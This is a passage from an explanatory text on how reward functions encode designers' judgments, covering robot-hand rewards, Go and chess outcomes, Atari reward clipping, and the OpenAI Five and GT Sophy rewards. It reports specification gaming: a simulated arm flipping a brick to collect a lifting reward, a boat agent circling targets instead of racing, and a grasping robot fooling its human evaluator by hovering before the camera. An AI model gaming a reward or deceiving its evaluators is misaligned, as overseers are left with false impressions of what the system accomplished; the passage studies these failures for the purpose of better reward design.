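| Dropping the object | Penalty of 20 | Penalty |
| Speed of the object | No term | Penalty |
| Effort | No term | Penalties on work and torque |
| Fingertips | No term | Bonus for being close to the object |

The bonus for the fingertips is

$$r_{\text{dist}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\;\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon+d(x_i,x_{\text{obj}})},\;c_2,\;c_3\right)$$

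where $d(x_i,x_{\text{obj}})$ is the distance from fingertip $i$ to the object and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The clip keeps each value between $c_2$ and $c_3$, so a fingertip that is already close enough gains nothing by moving closer.

Yin and colleagues say the bonus encourages the fingertips to approach the object and interact with it. This is mainly a belief about learning, since a hand that never touches an object can't learn to turn it. But the hand receives the bonus at every step, not just for approaching, so a policy that rolls the object with its palm receives less reward than one that turns it equally well with its fingertips. Dactyl learned fingertip grips without such a bonus, which suggests that the term may do little more than shorten training, although the hands, objects and sensors all differ.

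A designer who wanted a particular grip could penalize contact with the palm, as SayTap penalizes contact with the thighs and calves. Rewarding a set finger pose would have a similar effect to Digit's reward for keeping its arms near a set pose.

The reward term for turning the object shows how much can depend on a technical detail. An earlier project had rewarded the rate of rotation reported by the simulator. When Yin and colleagues tried this, the reported rate was very noisy, and the object often ended up vibrating around one pose instead of turning. They switched to measuring how far the object had turned between time steps, and the hand then learned to rotate it consistently. Both formulas were meant to reward the same behavior, and Yin and colleagues changed the formula because the simulator's reported rate was noisy.

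Some of the team's judgments are in the rules for ending an episode. An episode ends when the object moves too far from the middle of the palm or tilts too far from the chosen axis. The team added these rules to keep the hand from exploring unwanted movements, so they have some of the effect that a penalty could have had.

### The flipped brick

A mistake in a reward for handling objects can produce behavior that doesn't reflect anyone's judgment. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They first gave a reward of 1 for every time step in which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks.

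The team then added rewards for the earlier stages of the task:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the bricks are stacked}\\ 0.25+0.25\,c_{\text{stack}} & \text{if the arm has lifted the first brick}\\ 0.125 & \text{if the gripper is at the first brick}\\ 0.125\,c_{\text{reach}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c_{\text{reach}}$ measures how close the gripper is to the first brick, and $c_{\text{stack}}$ measures how close that brick is to its place on the second. Both run from 0 to 1. When the team rewarded only lifting and stacking, the arm slowly learned to lift the brick. With an added reward for reaching the brick, it learned to lift much faster but still didn't stack. It learned the whole task only with the full formula.

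While designing these terms, Popov and colleagues ran into several failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it kept holding the brick, because letting go would have lost it the reward for lifting before it received the one for stacking. In the best-known failure, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up.

The brick counted as lifted when it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, which the team thought was possible only if the arm was holding it. But in one version they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The DeepMind (2020) blog post that made the case famous identifies that point as the bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises this face even if the arm isn't holding the brick.

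The reward was a fixed amount for getting the brick's bottom face above 3 centimeters, according to a reply to a reader below the copy of the post published as Krakovna's *Specification gaming*. The post gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the face, and the reader had wondered why the arm didn't stack the brick upside down to raise the face further. Doing so would have been harder and earned no more for height.

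The designers assumed that a brick could be this high only if the arm was holding it. This was true of one point on the brick but not of the point they measured, so the arm could earn the reward by flipping the brick. Nobody wanted a flipped brick, so the arm's behavior doesn't reflect a human preference. Krakovna adds that a weaker learning algorithm might never have found the trick, so an error in a reward can do more harm as algorithms improve. The problem can also occur when people judge the results. In another project, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the person evaluating it by hovering between the object and the camera.

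Popov and colleagues also trained an arm without the extra rewards. They started each episode at a random point along a successful run by an arm that could already do the task. The new arm learned to stack with the stacking reward alone, in the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. This supports the view that the rewards for reaching and lifting were only aids to learning. But the earlier arm had probably needed a shaped reward to produce the successful runs, so the team's beliefs about the stages of the task may have indirectly influenced the new one.

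### Shaped rewards and human demonstrations

Demonstrations, like starting points, can replace shaping. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) compared shaped rewards with demonstrations on a simulated hand with 24 joints. The hand had to move a ball to a target, turn a pen, open a latched door and hammer a nail into a board.

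When rewarded only for completing the task, the hand succeeded only at turning the pen. It learned all four tasks with shaped rewards, which the team describes as careful and laborious to write. The other method began with 25 demonstrations of each task. For three tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset performed the movements. The policy first learned to imitate the demonstrations, then trained on the reward for completing the task, with an added pull toward the demonstrations. This pull shrank by 5 percent at every iteration, leaving about 8 percent of it after 50 iterations.

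| Task | Robot hours with a shaped reward | Robot hours with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the ball | 98 | 5.8 |
| Hammering | 50 | 6.1 |
| Opening the door | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Turning the pen | 96 | 3.3 |

The hours are the time needed to reach a 90 percent success rate. Unlike the demonstrations for the other tasks, those for the pen came from a policy that had trained for a long time on a shaped reward, because people found it hard to turn a virtual pen they couldn't feel. The pen result is therefore not evidence about human movement. A formula had produced the examples, as it had for the six-legged robot that learned from recordings of its own gait.

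The hands trained on shaped rewards also moved oddly. One held a finger in what the team calls an "unnatural, socially unacceptable" position while picking up the ball. Others gripped the hammer strangely or unlatched the door with an unnatural wrist movement. The hands trained with demonstrations moved more like people. The team judged this by eye and acknowledges that the quality of a movement is hard to measure.

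When Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the size and mass of the ball, the policy trained with demonstrations coped much better than the one trained with a shaped reward. They think this is because people's strategies for such tasks are robust but hard to express in a formula. A demonstration includes the strategy even if the person giving it couldn't explain it.

Dactyl complicates this explanation, because it also had no demonstrations, yet it used human-like grips and worked on a real hand. One difference is that OpenAI varied the block's size and mass, the friction and much else during training, which favors a secure grip. Training this way took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years in a simulator without such variation. Rajeswaran and colleagues also varied the object, but the hand with a shaped reward failed to learn in the time that had been enough for a single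 object. Demonstrations may therefore have served partly as a shortcut to a grip that much longer training could also have found. That would not explain everything, since a grip can be secure and still include a rude gesture.

### Task reward and heuristic reward

A designer who can't get rid of shaping can at least keep it from overriding the task. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, divide the reward into two parts. The task reward measures success, for instance 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. The heuristic reward contains everything that people add to help the robot get there. If $J$ is the return from the task reward and $H$ the return from the heuristic one, their method, HEPO, looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

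$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)+H(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H)$$

where $\pi_H$ is a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. The heuristic can influence the robot as long as the robot does at least as well at the task as $\pi_H$ does.

HEPO trains both policies at the same time on shared experience. At each time step, the main policy receives the reward $(1+\alpha)\,r+h$, where $r$ is the task reward and $h$ is the heuristic reward. The algorithm raises $\alpha$ when the main policy does worse at the task than $\pi_H$, giving the task reward more weight, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the main policy does better. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed balance between the two rewards.

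The team tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, most of which involve two robot hands. Training on the task reward alone generally did worse than training on the heuristic alone, even when success was the only measure. A fixed mixture of the two did slightly worse than the heuristic alone. HEPO had a 62 percent chance of beating the heuristic policy, a modest but statistically significant advantage.

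Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the guarantee of an unchanged best policy rarely holds in practice. A simpler explanation is that the guarantee holds but training didn't find the best policy. The test was also hard for shaping because the team used existing heuristic rewards as potentials. Those rewards were designed to be given at each time step, so they may not be good estimates of how close a robot is to success.

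A second experiment was close to the encoding test, run on real people. Twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for training the same simulated arm to open a cabinet. They could watch videos of the trained robot and revise their formulas, but they had little time. The students weighted the terms differently, and two got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. These differences reflect skill and haste as well as opinion, so they don't show how much the students disagreed about what the robot should do.

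The team then trained the arm on each student's reward, with and without HEPO. On a scale where 1 is the performance with the experts' original reward, ordinary training averaged 0.44 and HEPO 0.94, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs. HEPO did clearly better with nine of the twelve rewards and made the result depend much less on who had written the reward.

This is an advantage if the heuristic contains only beliefs about learning. If it also contains preferences, HEPO can weaken those too. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid whose heuristic reward encourages a human-like walk, which might prevent it from discovering a faster one. They treat the human-like walk as an obstacle to the task, but a designer who wanted the robot to walk like a person would not want HEPO to weaken that reward. Similarly, a robot that helps people wash could finish the job while pressing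 too hard. To protect a preference for gentleness, its designer would have to include gentle handling in the task reward.

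## Scores that games supply

A designer who trains an agent to play a game often doesn't need to write a reward function, because the game already has a score. But someone still decided what earns points and how many, usually the game's inventor, a tournament body or a software company. Researchers who use the score as a reward adopt those decisions.

### Win, draw and loss

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the end of the game (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) can also end in a draw, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) added a reward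 of 0 for a draw when they trained AlphaZero, the successor that learned all three games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

With only two outcomes, the exact numbers don't matter. If a win earns $w$ and a loss earns $\ell$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\ell+(w-\ell)\,P(\text{win})$$

so every choice with $w>\ell$ ranks strategies by their probability of winning. Two designers who both want the program to win have nothing left to disagree about. A draw adds one free number, its value relative to a win and a loss. A reward based on the winning margin leaves the designer a whole curve to choose.

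The researchers also had to decide what counts as a result. Under the rules people use, the score of a Go game is undefined until the players have settled the boundaries of their territories. AlphaGo Zero's training therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a result for any position. It also cut games off after 722 moves. AlphaZero's chess and shogi games counted as draws if they exceeded a limit based on the typical length of a game. The researchers seem to have made these choices for practical reasons, to keep training going.

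A reward that arrives only at the end of a game is sparse, but self-play makes it easier to learn from because an agent facing an equally strong opponent wins about as often as it loses. For Dota 2 and Gran Turismo, designers added other rewards to the game's result.

### Slack moves

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as explaining that the program "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", regardless of the margin.

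A program with this aim often gives points away when it is ahead. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, describe the reason with a curve for the probability of winning:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

where $m$ is the expected final margin in points and $\beta$ is larger when the outcome is more certain. Take $\beta=1$. In an even game, a move that wastes three points cuts the chance of winning from 50 percent to 5. For a player who is ten points ahead, the same waste lowers it from 99.995 percent to 99.91. A difference that small is easily lost among the errors in the program's own estimates.

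The curve is just as flat for a player who is far behind. In 2016, AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking*, AlphaGo's play collapsed once its chance of winning had dropped. It made threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost it points or future opportunities.

### KataGo's score term

Using the margin itself as the reward would penalize wasted points, but Morandin and colleagues doubt that it would work well. A single point can decide who wins, and they expect this to make training unstable.

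Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, combined the two. The program KataGo maximizes

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin and $b$ is the width of the board. The weight $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. Before each search for a move, the program sets $x_0$ to the margin that its neural network currently predicts.

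The arctangent is steepest at $x_0$ and flattens on both sides. On a full-sized board with $c=0.5$, one more point is worth about 0.017 near the predicted margin but about 0.003 when the margin is 40 points away from the prediction. Because KataGo keeps recentering the curve on the predicted margin, extra points still matter in a game that is already won. Wu chose this shape to reward likely improvements while giving little reward for unlikely large ones.

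Suppose White can choose between two plans. The safe plan wins by half a point 98 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5 points. The risky plan wins by 20.5 points 80 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 9.5 points. Suppose also that the predicted margin in KataGo's formula is half a point.

| Reward | Safe plan | Risky plan | Chance of winning at which the risky plan becomes better |
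|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 0.96 | 0.60 | 98% |
| KataGo's formula, $c=0.5$ | 0.96 | 0.78 | 88% |
| Margin in points | 0.46 | 14.5 | 33% |

The win reward and the margin reward rank the two plans in opposite orders. KataGo's formula still ranks the safe plan higher, but a win by 20 points would offset a drop of ten percentage points in the chance of winning. At the later weight of 0.4, it would offset a drop of nine.

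Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analyzing people's games and for playing with a handicap. Someone studying the endgame wants to see the best moves even when the winner is no longer in doubt. The term therefore encodes a judgment about what players want from the program, and the weight $c$ sets how much winning chance the program will trade for a better score.

KataGo also uses the score in a way that carries no such preference. Its network is trained to predict the final margin and who will own each point of the board, as well as who will win. Wu found that this noticeably sped up learning, since a win or loss alone gives the network little information about which part of the board it misjudged.

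### What a larger margin costs

Morandin and colleagues measured the trade-off between winning by more points and winning more often on a 9-by-9 board. They left their trained networks unchanged and altered only what the search for a move maximized. The altered search evaluated positions as if the opponent had received enough extra points to make the game nearly even, so every point seemed to matter. In other versions, the search added these points only when the program's chance of winning was above 50 or 70 percent.

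The table shows results for three strong networks playing White. Each faced an unchanged copy of itself and a much weaker network, in 400 games per setting split between the two colors. The margins are averages over the games the strong network won.

| What the search maximized | Wins against a copy | Margin | Wins against the weak network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 69% | 8.9 | 97% | 7.5 |
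| Margin, always | 51% | 16.5 | 85% | 28.9 |
| Margin when the chance exceeded 50% | 53% | 22.2 | 91% | 36.2 |
| Margin when the chance exceeded 70% | 60% | 17.1 | 90% | 30.8 |

The margin-seeking search won by far more points but won less often. The drop in win rate was worst for Black, the weaker side in this experiment, which went from winning 30 percent of games against a copy of itself to winning fewer than 1 percent. A player who is behind takes the wrong risks when acting as if the game were even. Restricting the margin-seeking search to winning positions brought Black back to between 27 and 29 percent.

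The preference for a large margin showed up in play without any retraining. The networks were identical and only the quantity to be maximized differed, so this is about as clean a test as the subject offers of whether a preference carries over into behavior.

### Komi

Black moves first in Go, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. The correct komi is a mathematical fact, the margin by which Black would win if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute it for the full board, so Go organizations have estimated it from the results of human games. Japan's Go association raised komi from 5.5 to 6.5 points in 2002 because Black had been winning 51.855 percent of games. Komi is 7.5 points under Chinese rules.

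Komi, the points White receives for moving second, reflects the judgment that a fair game gives both sides equal chances. Its half point reflects a second judgment, that a game should have a winner. Komi also brought human data into AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human games. The system played its matches with the Chinese komi of 7.5, which people had settled on by looking at who won human games.

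The match with Ke Jie shows how much can depend on this number. Ke finished seven points ahead on the board, but he played Black, so AlphaGo received 7.5 points and won by half a point. With a komi of 6.5, Ke would have won with the same final position, although AlphaGo would presumably have aimed for a different one.

The standard komi isn't fair on every board. When Morandin and colleagues' strong networks played themselves on the small board with a komi of 7.5, they won about 75 percent of games as White and 23 percent as Black. Wu trained KataGo with komi drawn at random, usually within a point or two of 7 but occasionally far from it. A KataGo user can therefore decide what komi is fair.

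### The value of a draw

AlphaZero's reward is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that engines that maximize winning chances in this way implicitly count a draw as half a win. Suppose a player can take a certain draw or gamble on a line that wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses. Under AlphaZero's reward, the gamble has the higher expected score when $2p-1>0$, which means $p$ is above 50 percent. Football leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw, which makes a draw worth −1/3 on AlphaZero's scale. The gamble is then better whenever $p$ is above 33 percent, which encourages the extra risk-taking that football's organizers evidently wanted.

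Programs can also set their own value for a draw while they search for a move, which chess programmers call contempt. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) tested several such values in the board game Awari. The program took a guaranteed draw whenever its expected result was below a threshold, and the best threshold for two versions of the program was around 0, the official value of a draw.

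In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), AI models wrote chess engines and revised them after seeing the results. Claude Fable 5 programmed its engine to raise the value of a draw from 0.6 pawns to 9 as a game approached the move limit. Claude Opus 5 programmed its engine to value a draw in a lost position as highly as being 1.2 pawns ahead. A draw still counted as half a point in the final result, so the inflated values reflected the models' tactical beliefs about when to settle for a draw.

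Changing how a game scores its results doesn't always change the play much. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes training AlphaZero on a version of chess in which stalemate, normally a draw, is a win for the player who forces it. At first glance, AlphaZero's games looked almost the same as ordinary chess.

### Points in Atari games

Video games usually award points throughout play. The makers of the games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, presumably chose the points to keep people interested, for instance by making a dangerous chase worth more than a safe snack. Researchers later turned the same points into a measure of an agent's skill. To compare games with very different scores, they use

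$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\lvert\text{human}-\text{random}\rvert}$$

which is 0 for an agent that presses buttons at random and 1 for one that scores as well as a human tester.

DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015, learned dozens of these games with a single set of training settings. The size of each correction to its network depends on the size of the rewards, so settings that suit a game with rewards of 1 may fail in a game with rewards of 1,000. The designers dealt with this by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1:

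$$r_{\text{clipped}}=\max(-1,\min(1,r))$$

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 is harmless in Pong, where no reward falls outside that range, but not in Ms. Pac-Man. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 25 points and a ghost between 100 and 1,600. If the player has time either to catch a 1,600-point ghost or to eat ten pellets, the ghost adds far more to the score than the pellets' 250 points, but with clipping the agent receives a reward of 1 for the ghost and a total of 10 for the pellets.

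| Plan | Points in the game | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the ghost | 1,600 | 1 |
| Eat ten pellets | 250 | 10 |

DQN clips rewards, so a ghost worth 64 pellets in the game's own points is worth the same as one pellet to the agent. The agent therefore learns to collect as many rewards as it can, whatever their size. DQN's designers didn't have to decide what a ghost should be worth to write the clipping formula, but by using it they overrode the game designers' judgment that a ghost is worth more than a pellet.

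The researchers still judged the agent by its unclipped score. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists clipping as one way agents pursue a handcrafted objective different from the one people use to evaluate them.

### Restoring the real points

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It keeps running estimates of the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of the returns that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on the normalized value

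$$\tilde Y=\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. A ghost is still worth 64 pellets, and the numbers used for learning stay at a manageable size.

Researchers trained an improved version of DQN on 57 games, once with reward clipping and once with Pop-Art. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games. The median difference in normalized score was only 0.4 percentage points, but Pop-Art did much better in some games, such as Centipede and Gopher, and much worse in others, such as Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

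The agents also behaved differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with clipping showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, an air combat game, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot down the mothership, which earned many points and moved it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved, and it ended up with more points because this strategy was safer.

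An agent can therefore score worse when it learns from the true score. Van Hasselt and colleagues think this is partly because both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so rewards more than about a dozen seconds away hardly counted. The grid animal with the thirst penalty is a similar case.

Later work is mixed on whether clipping hurts. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent to play all 57 games. Its median normalized score was 110 percent with both clipping and Pop-Art, and 101 percent with Pop-Art alone. Without Pop-Art, the agent reached barely 60 percent with clipping and nearly 0 without it. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping works so well because collecting many rewards regardless of size "happens to be well-aligned with the design of many Atari games". In those games, the play that earns the most clipped reward is mostly the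 play that earns the most points.

Many later agents compress the returns instead, using a function that shrinks large values much more than small ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this became the dominant method for agents that learn from unclipped Atari scores, including Agent57. A larger return still has a larger compressed value, so the agent can learn that eating a ghost scores more than eating a pellet.

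### The boat that never finished

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in a set of tests for racing agents.

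The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish the race. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The game's designer was making a game for people, who already know what a race is, so the points only had to make the trip more interesting. That makes it hard to blame the designer for letting the targets reappear and putting three of them where a boat could circle. The scoring rule did encode the designer's judgment that hitting targets deserves points, and that judgment was transmitted to the agent, which hit a great many of them.

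The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the reward did not include that goal. They had treated earning points as the aim of the race, and they made the same mistake in their measure of success. Anyone who looked only at the normalized score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

DeepMind describes the boat's case differently, as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. That would make it the same kind of failure as the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. But according to OpenAI, the points were the whole score, so there was no other reward for them to shape.

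OpenAI's suggested remedies include demonstrations by human players and human ratings of the agent's behavior. Both would teach the agent that the goal of a race is to finish, which the game's designer could leave out of the score because players already knew it.

### Is winning free of human preference?

There is a fairly strong case that the reward for a game like Go does not depend on the designer's judgment. The rules settle who has won, and every reward that puts a win above a loss ranks strategies in the same way. AlphaZero's play also shows no sign of favoring elegant or quick wins. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* says of a game that AlphaZero won slowly that "a win is a win!" A designer who loved quick attacks and one who loved patient defense could both have used the same reward, with no way to express their different preferences in it.

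The +1 and −1 depend on choices people had already made about how many points White should receive, whether a game may be drawn and what a draw is worth. Rule-makers made these choices, not DeepMind's researchers. The choices can fairly be described as just defining the game AlphaZero was given to play, but that definition still contains a human preference.

Wu wrote a different reward for the same game with the same rules, which is a harder case for the formal view. By the encoding test, a reward for winning alone therefore contains at least the judgment that the margin of victory doesn't matter. Tournament players share that judgment because a half-point win counts as a full win, but a student who wants to learn endgames may not.

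A program can also follow every rule of Go without being rewarded for winning. A program meant to keep a beginner interested might do best by losing narrowly about half the time, and its designer could reward it for a final margin close to zero.

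## Rewards that designers add to games

Designers often add rewards to a game's own result even when they want the agent to win. In a long game, the win comes too late for an agent early in training to learn much from it, and in some games a player can win through play that others consider foul. OpenAI faced the first problem with the battle game Dota 2, and Sony faced both with the racing game Gran Turismo.

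### The reward for OpenAI Five

Two teams of five play Dota 2. Each player controls a hero, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient, the main building in its base. Heroes collect gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march down three lanes between the bases. Gold buys equipment, and experience makes a hero stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each of OpenAI's heroes made roughly 20,000 decisions in that time.

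The agent OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself, and it beat the world champions in April 2019. The only data from human games concerned the items that heroes usually buy, which the team used to vary the equipment in training. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) say they wanted to maximize the chance of beating professional players, but their reward included much more than winning. OpenAI (2018) described it as mostly "metrics humans track to decide how they're doing in the game", such as wealth, kills and deaths.

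An earlier version of the weights is also public. In *Dota Reward Function*, dfarhi (2018) says that "our local Dota experts" set them at the start of the project and that the team had adjusted them only a handful of times since.

| What the reward counts | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, per unit | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | 2 |
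| Mana (energy for spells), as a share of the maximum | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Striking the last blow against an enemy creep | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Striking the last blow against a creep of one's own side | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 6 |
| Winning, including damage to the ancient | 10 | 10 |
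| Losing the courier, which carries items | – | −2 |
| Gaining the Aegis, which revives a dead hero | – | 5 |

The two versions divided the 10 points for winning differently. The 2018 version gave 5 points for the health that the ancient lost, 2.5 for its fall and a bonus of 2.5. The 2019 version gave 5 for the lost health and 5 for the win.

The designers wanted heroes to kill enemy heroes, although one can't tell this from the negative sign of the weight on kills. A kill also brings gold and experience, which the reward counts separately, and the designers thought these rewarded kills too much. If a kill yields 300 gold and 200 experience, those two terms add 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 points, and subtracting 0.6 for the kill leaves 1.6.

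By 2019, the last blow against an enemy creep also had a negative weight, for the same reason. Berner and colleagues put its total value, including gold and experience, at about 0.4, compared with about 0.72 if the 2018 weight had been kept. They don't mention the change of sign, so the designers may have changed their minds, or the earlier list may contain a misprint.

The health term follows a curve. A hero with a share $x$ of its full health has a health score of

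$$\frac{x+1-(1-x)^4}{2}$$

With the weight of 2, a hero loses 0.56 points when its health falls from full to half, and 1.44 points when it falls from half to zero. The curve therefore reflects the view that health matters most when a hero is close to death. The team never tuned the curve after setting it.

The reward weights omit some common opinions about the game. Human teams usually give "support" heroes low priority for gold, but the reward gave every hero the same 0.006 per unit of gold. OpenAI Five instead let its support heroes have plenty of gold and experience early on. Experts who were sure of the usual practice could have written it into the reward.

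One term in the reward came from a bug rather than a designer's judgment. For a while, it subtracted a large amount when a hero reached level 25, and the agent still beat amateur teams.

### Opponents, teammates and time

The training program then adjusted these rewards in three ways. Let $\rho_i$ be the reward that hero $i$ has earned so far. The program first subtracted the average reward of the five enemies:

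$$\rho_i\leftarrow\rho_i-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{enemies}}\rho_j$$

The rewards of all ten heroes then add up to zero. Without this step, two copies of the agent might have learned to both earn more reward, for instance by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. The correction also gives a team a reason to defend its towers, because the team loses whatever reward the enemy gains by destroying them.

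The second adjustment shares rewards within a team, using a number $\tau$ that the designers called team spirit:

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar\rho$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 5 points and its teammates earn none. At a team spirit of 0.2, the hero keeps 4.2 points and each teammate gets 0.2. At 0.97, the hero keeps 1.12 and each teammate gets 0.97. Team spirit rose from 0.2 to 0.97 during training in the 2018 version, and from 0.3 to 1 in the 2019 version.

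The final value follows from the goal, since a team wins or loses together. The low starting value reflects a belief that heroes learn faster when each first sees the results of its own actions. Tests supported this belief, as a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very beginning of training and 0.5 was fastest a little later. The researchers expected 1 to be best late in training but did not test it. After the matches of June 2018, the commentator Blitz said the agent felt like "five selfless players", and team spirit probably contributed a lot to that impression.

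The third adjustment reduces rewards as the game goes on:

$$r_i\leftarrow r_i\times 0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where $T$ is the time in minutes since the start. At 30 minutes, a reward counts for 0.216 of its initial value. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and earn far more near the end, so without this scaling the agent would learn mostly from the late game. But dfarhi notes that a bad start can be hard to recover from.

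In 2018, the scaling also applied to winning, so a win at 30 minutes was worth 2.16 points instead of 10. The 2019 version does not scale the reward for the win itself. If it still scales the 5 points for damage to the ancient, the same win is worth about 6.1 points.

Discounting further reduced the weight of the win. By the end of the training run that OpenAI described in June 2018, a reward lost half its value for every five minutes of delay. At the start of a 30-minute game, the 2.16 points for winning therefore added only about 0.03 to a hero's return, as much as picking up 6 units of gold. So for most of the game, the agent was learning from its designers' ideas about what leads to a win.

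### Rewarding only the win

OpenAI twice tested how well an agent could play without those ideas. In the one-on-one version of the game, an agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly. It reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while the best agent trained on the full reward reached 90.

Berner and colleagues repeated the test in a small experiment with full teams, using a different rating scale on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. The agent reached 155, enough to consistently beat a hand-programmed opponent rated about 100. It needed far more games than an agent with the full reward. It also played the opening less well, although it learned to coordinate fights near the end. The researchers had lengthened the agent's planning horizon from three minutes to an hour, so the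 reward was not the only difference.

One of the designers' more specific rewards turned out to be unnecessary. In the one-player version, the team had rewarded creep blocking, in which a hero slows its own creeps by standing in their way. A team member later went on vacation and left an agent training for two-against-two games without that reward, and it had learned creep blocking by the time he came back.

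The agents had learned to move as a group of five, which won fights but gave up the resources in the other lanes. To discourage this, the team also randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes in training and penalized it for leaving them early in the game. When the team later trained without this rule, the results were about as good.

### GT Sophy's reward

In Dota 2, the software enforces the rules. Sony AI's *Peeking Under the Hood of GT Sophy* explains that in top-level racing, judges called stewards decide whether a driver has broken the rules of etiquette. An agent rewarded only for its finishing position would have no reason to respect rules that the game doesn't enforce.

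GT Sophy is Sony's agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) built the agent's reward as a weighted sum and tuned the weights by hand. The table gives each term before weighting.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Progress along the track | $l'-l$, or 0 while off the track |
| Leaving the track | $-(t'_{\text{off}}-t_{\text{off}})\,v'^2$ |
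| Touching a wall | $-(t'_{\text{wall}}-t_{\text{wall}})\,v'^2$ |
| Sliding tires | $-\sum_{k=1}^{4}\min(\lvert s'_k\rvert,1)\,\lvert\theta'_k\rvert$ |
| Gaining on nearby opponents | $\sum_i(d_i-d'_i)$ |
| Any collision with a car | −1 |
| Running into a car ahead | $-\lVert \mathbf{v}'-\mathbf{v}'_i\rVert^2$ |
| Unsporting collision | −1 |

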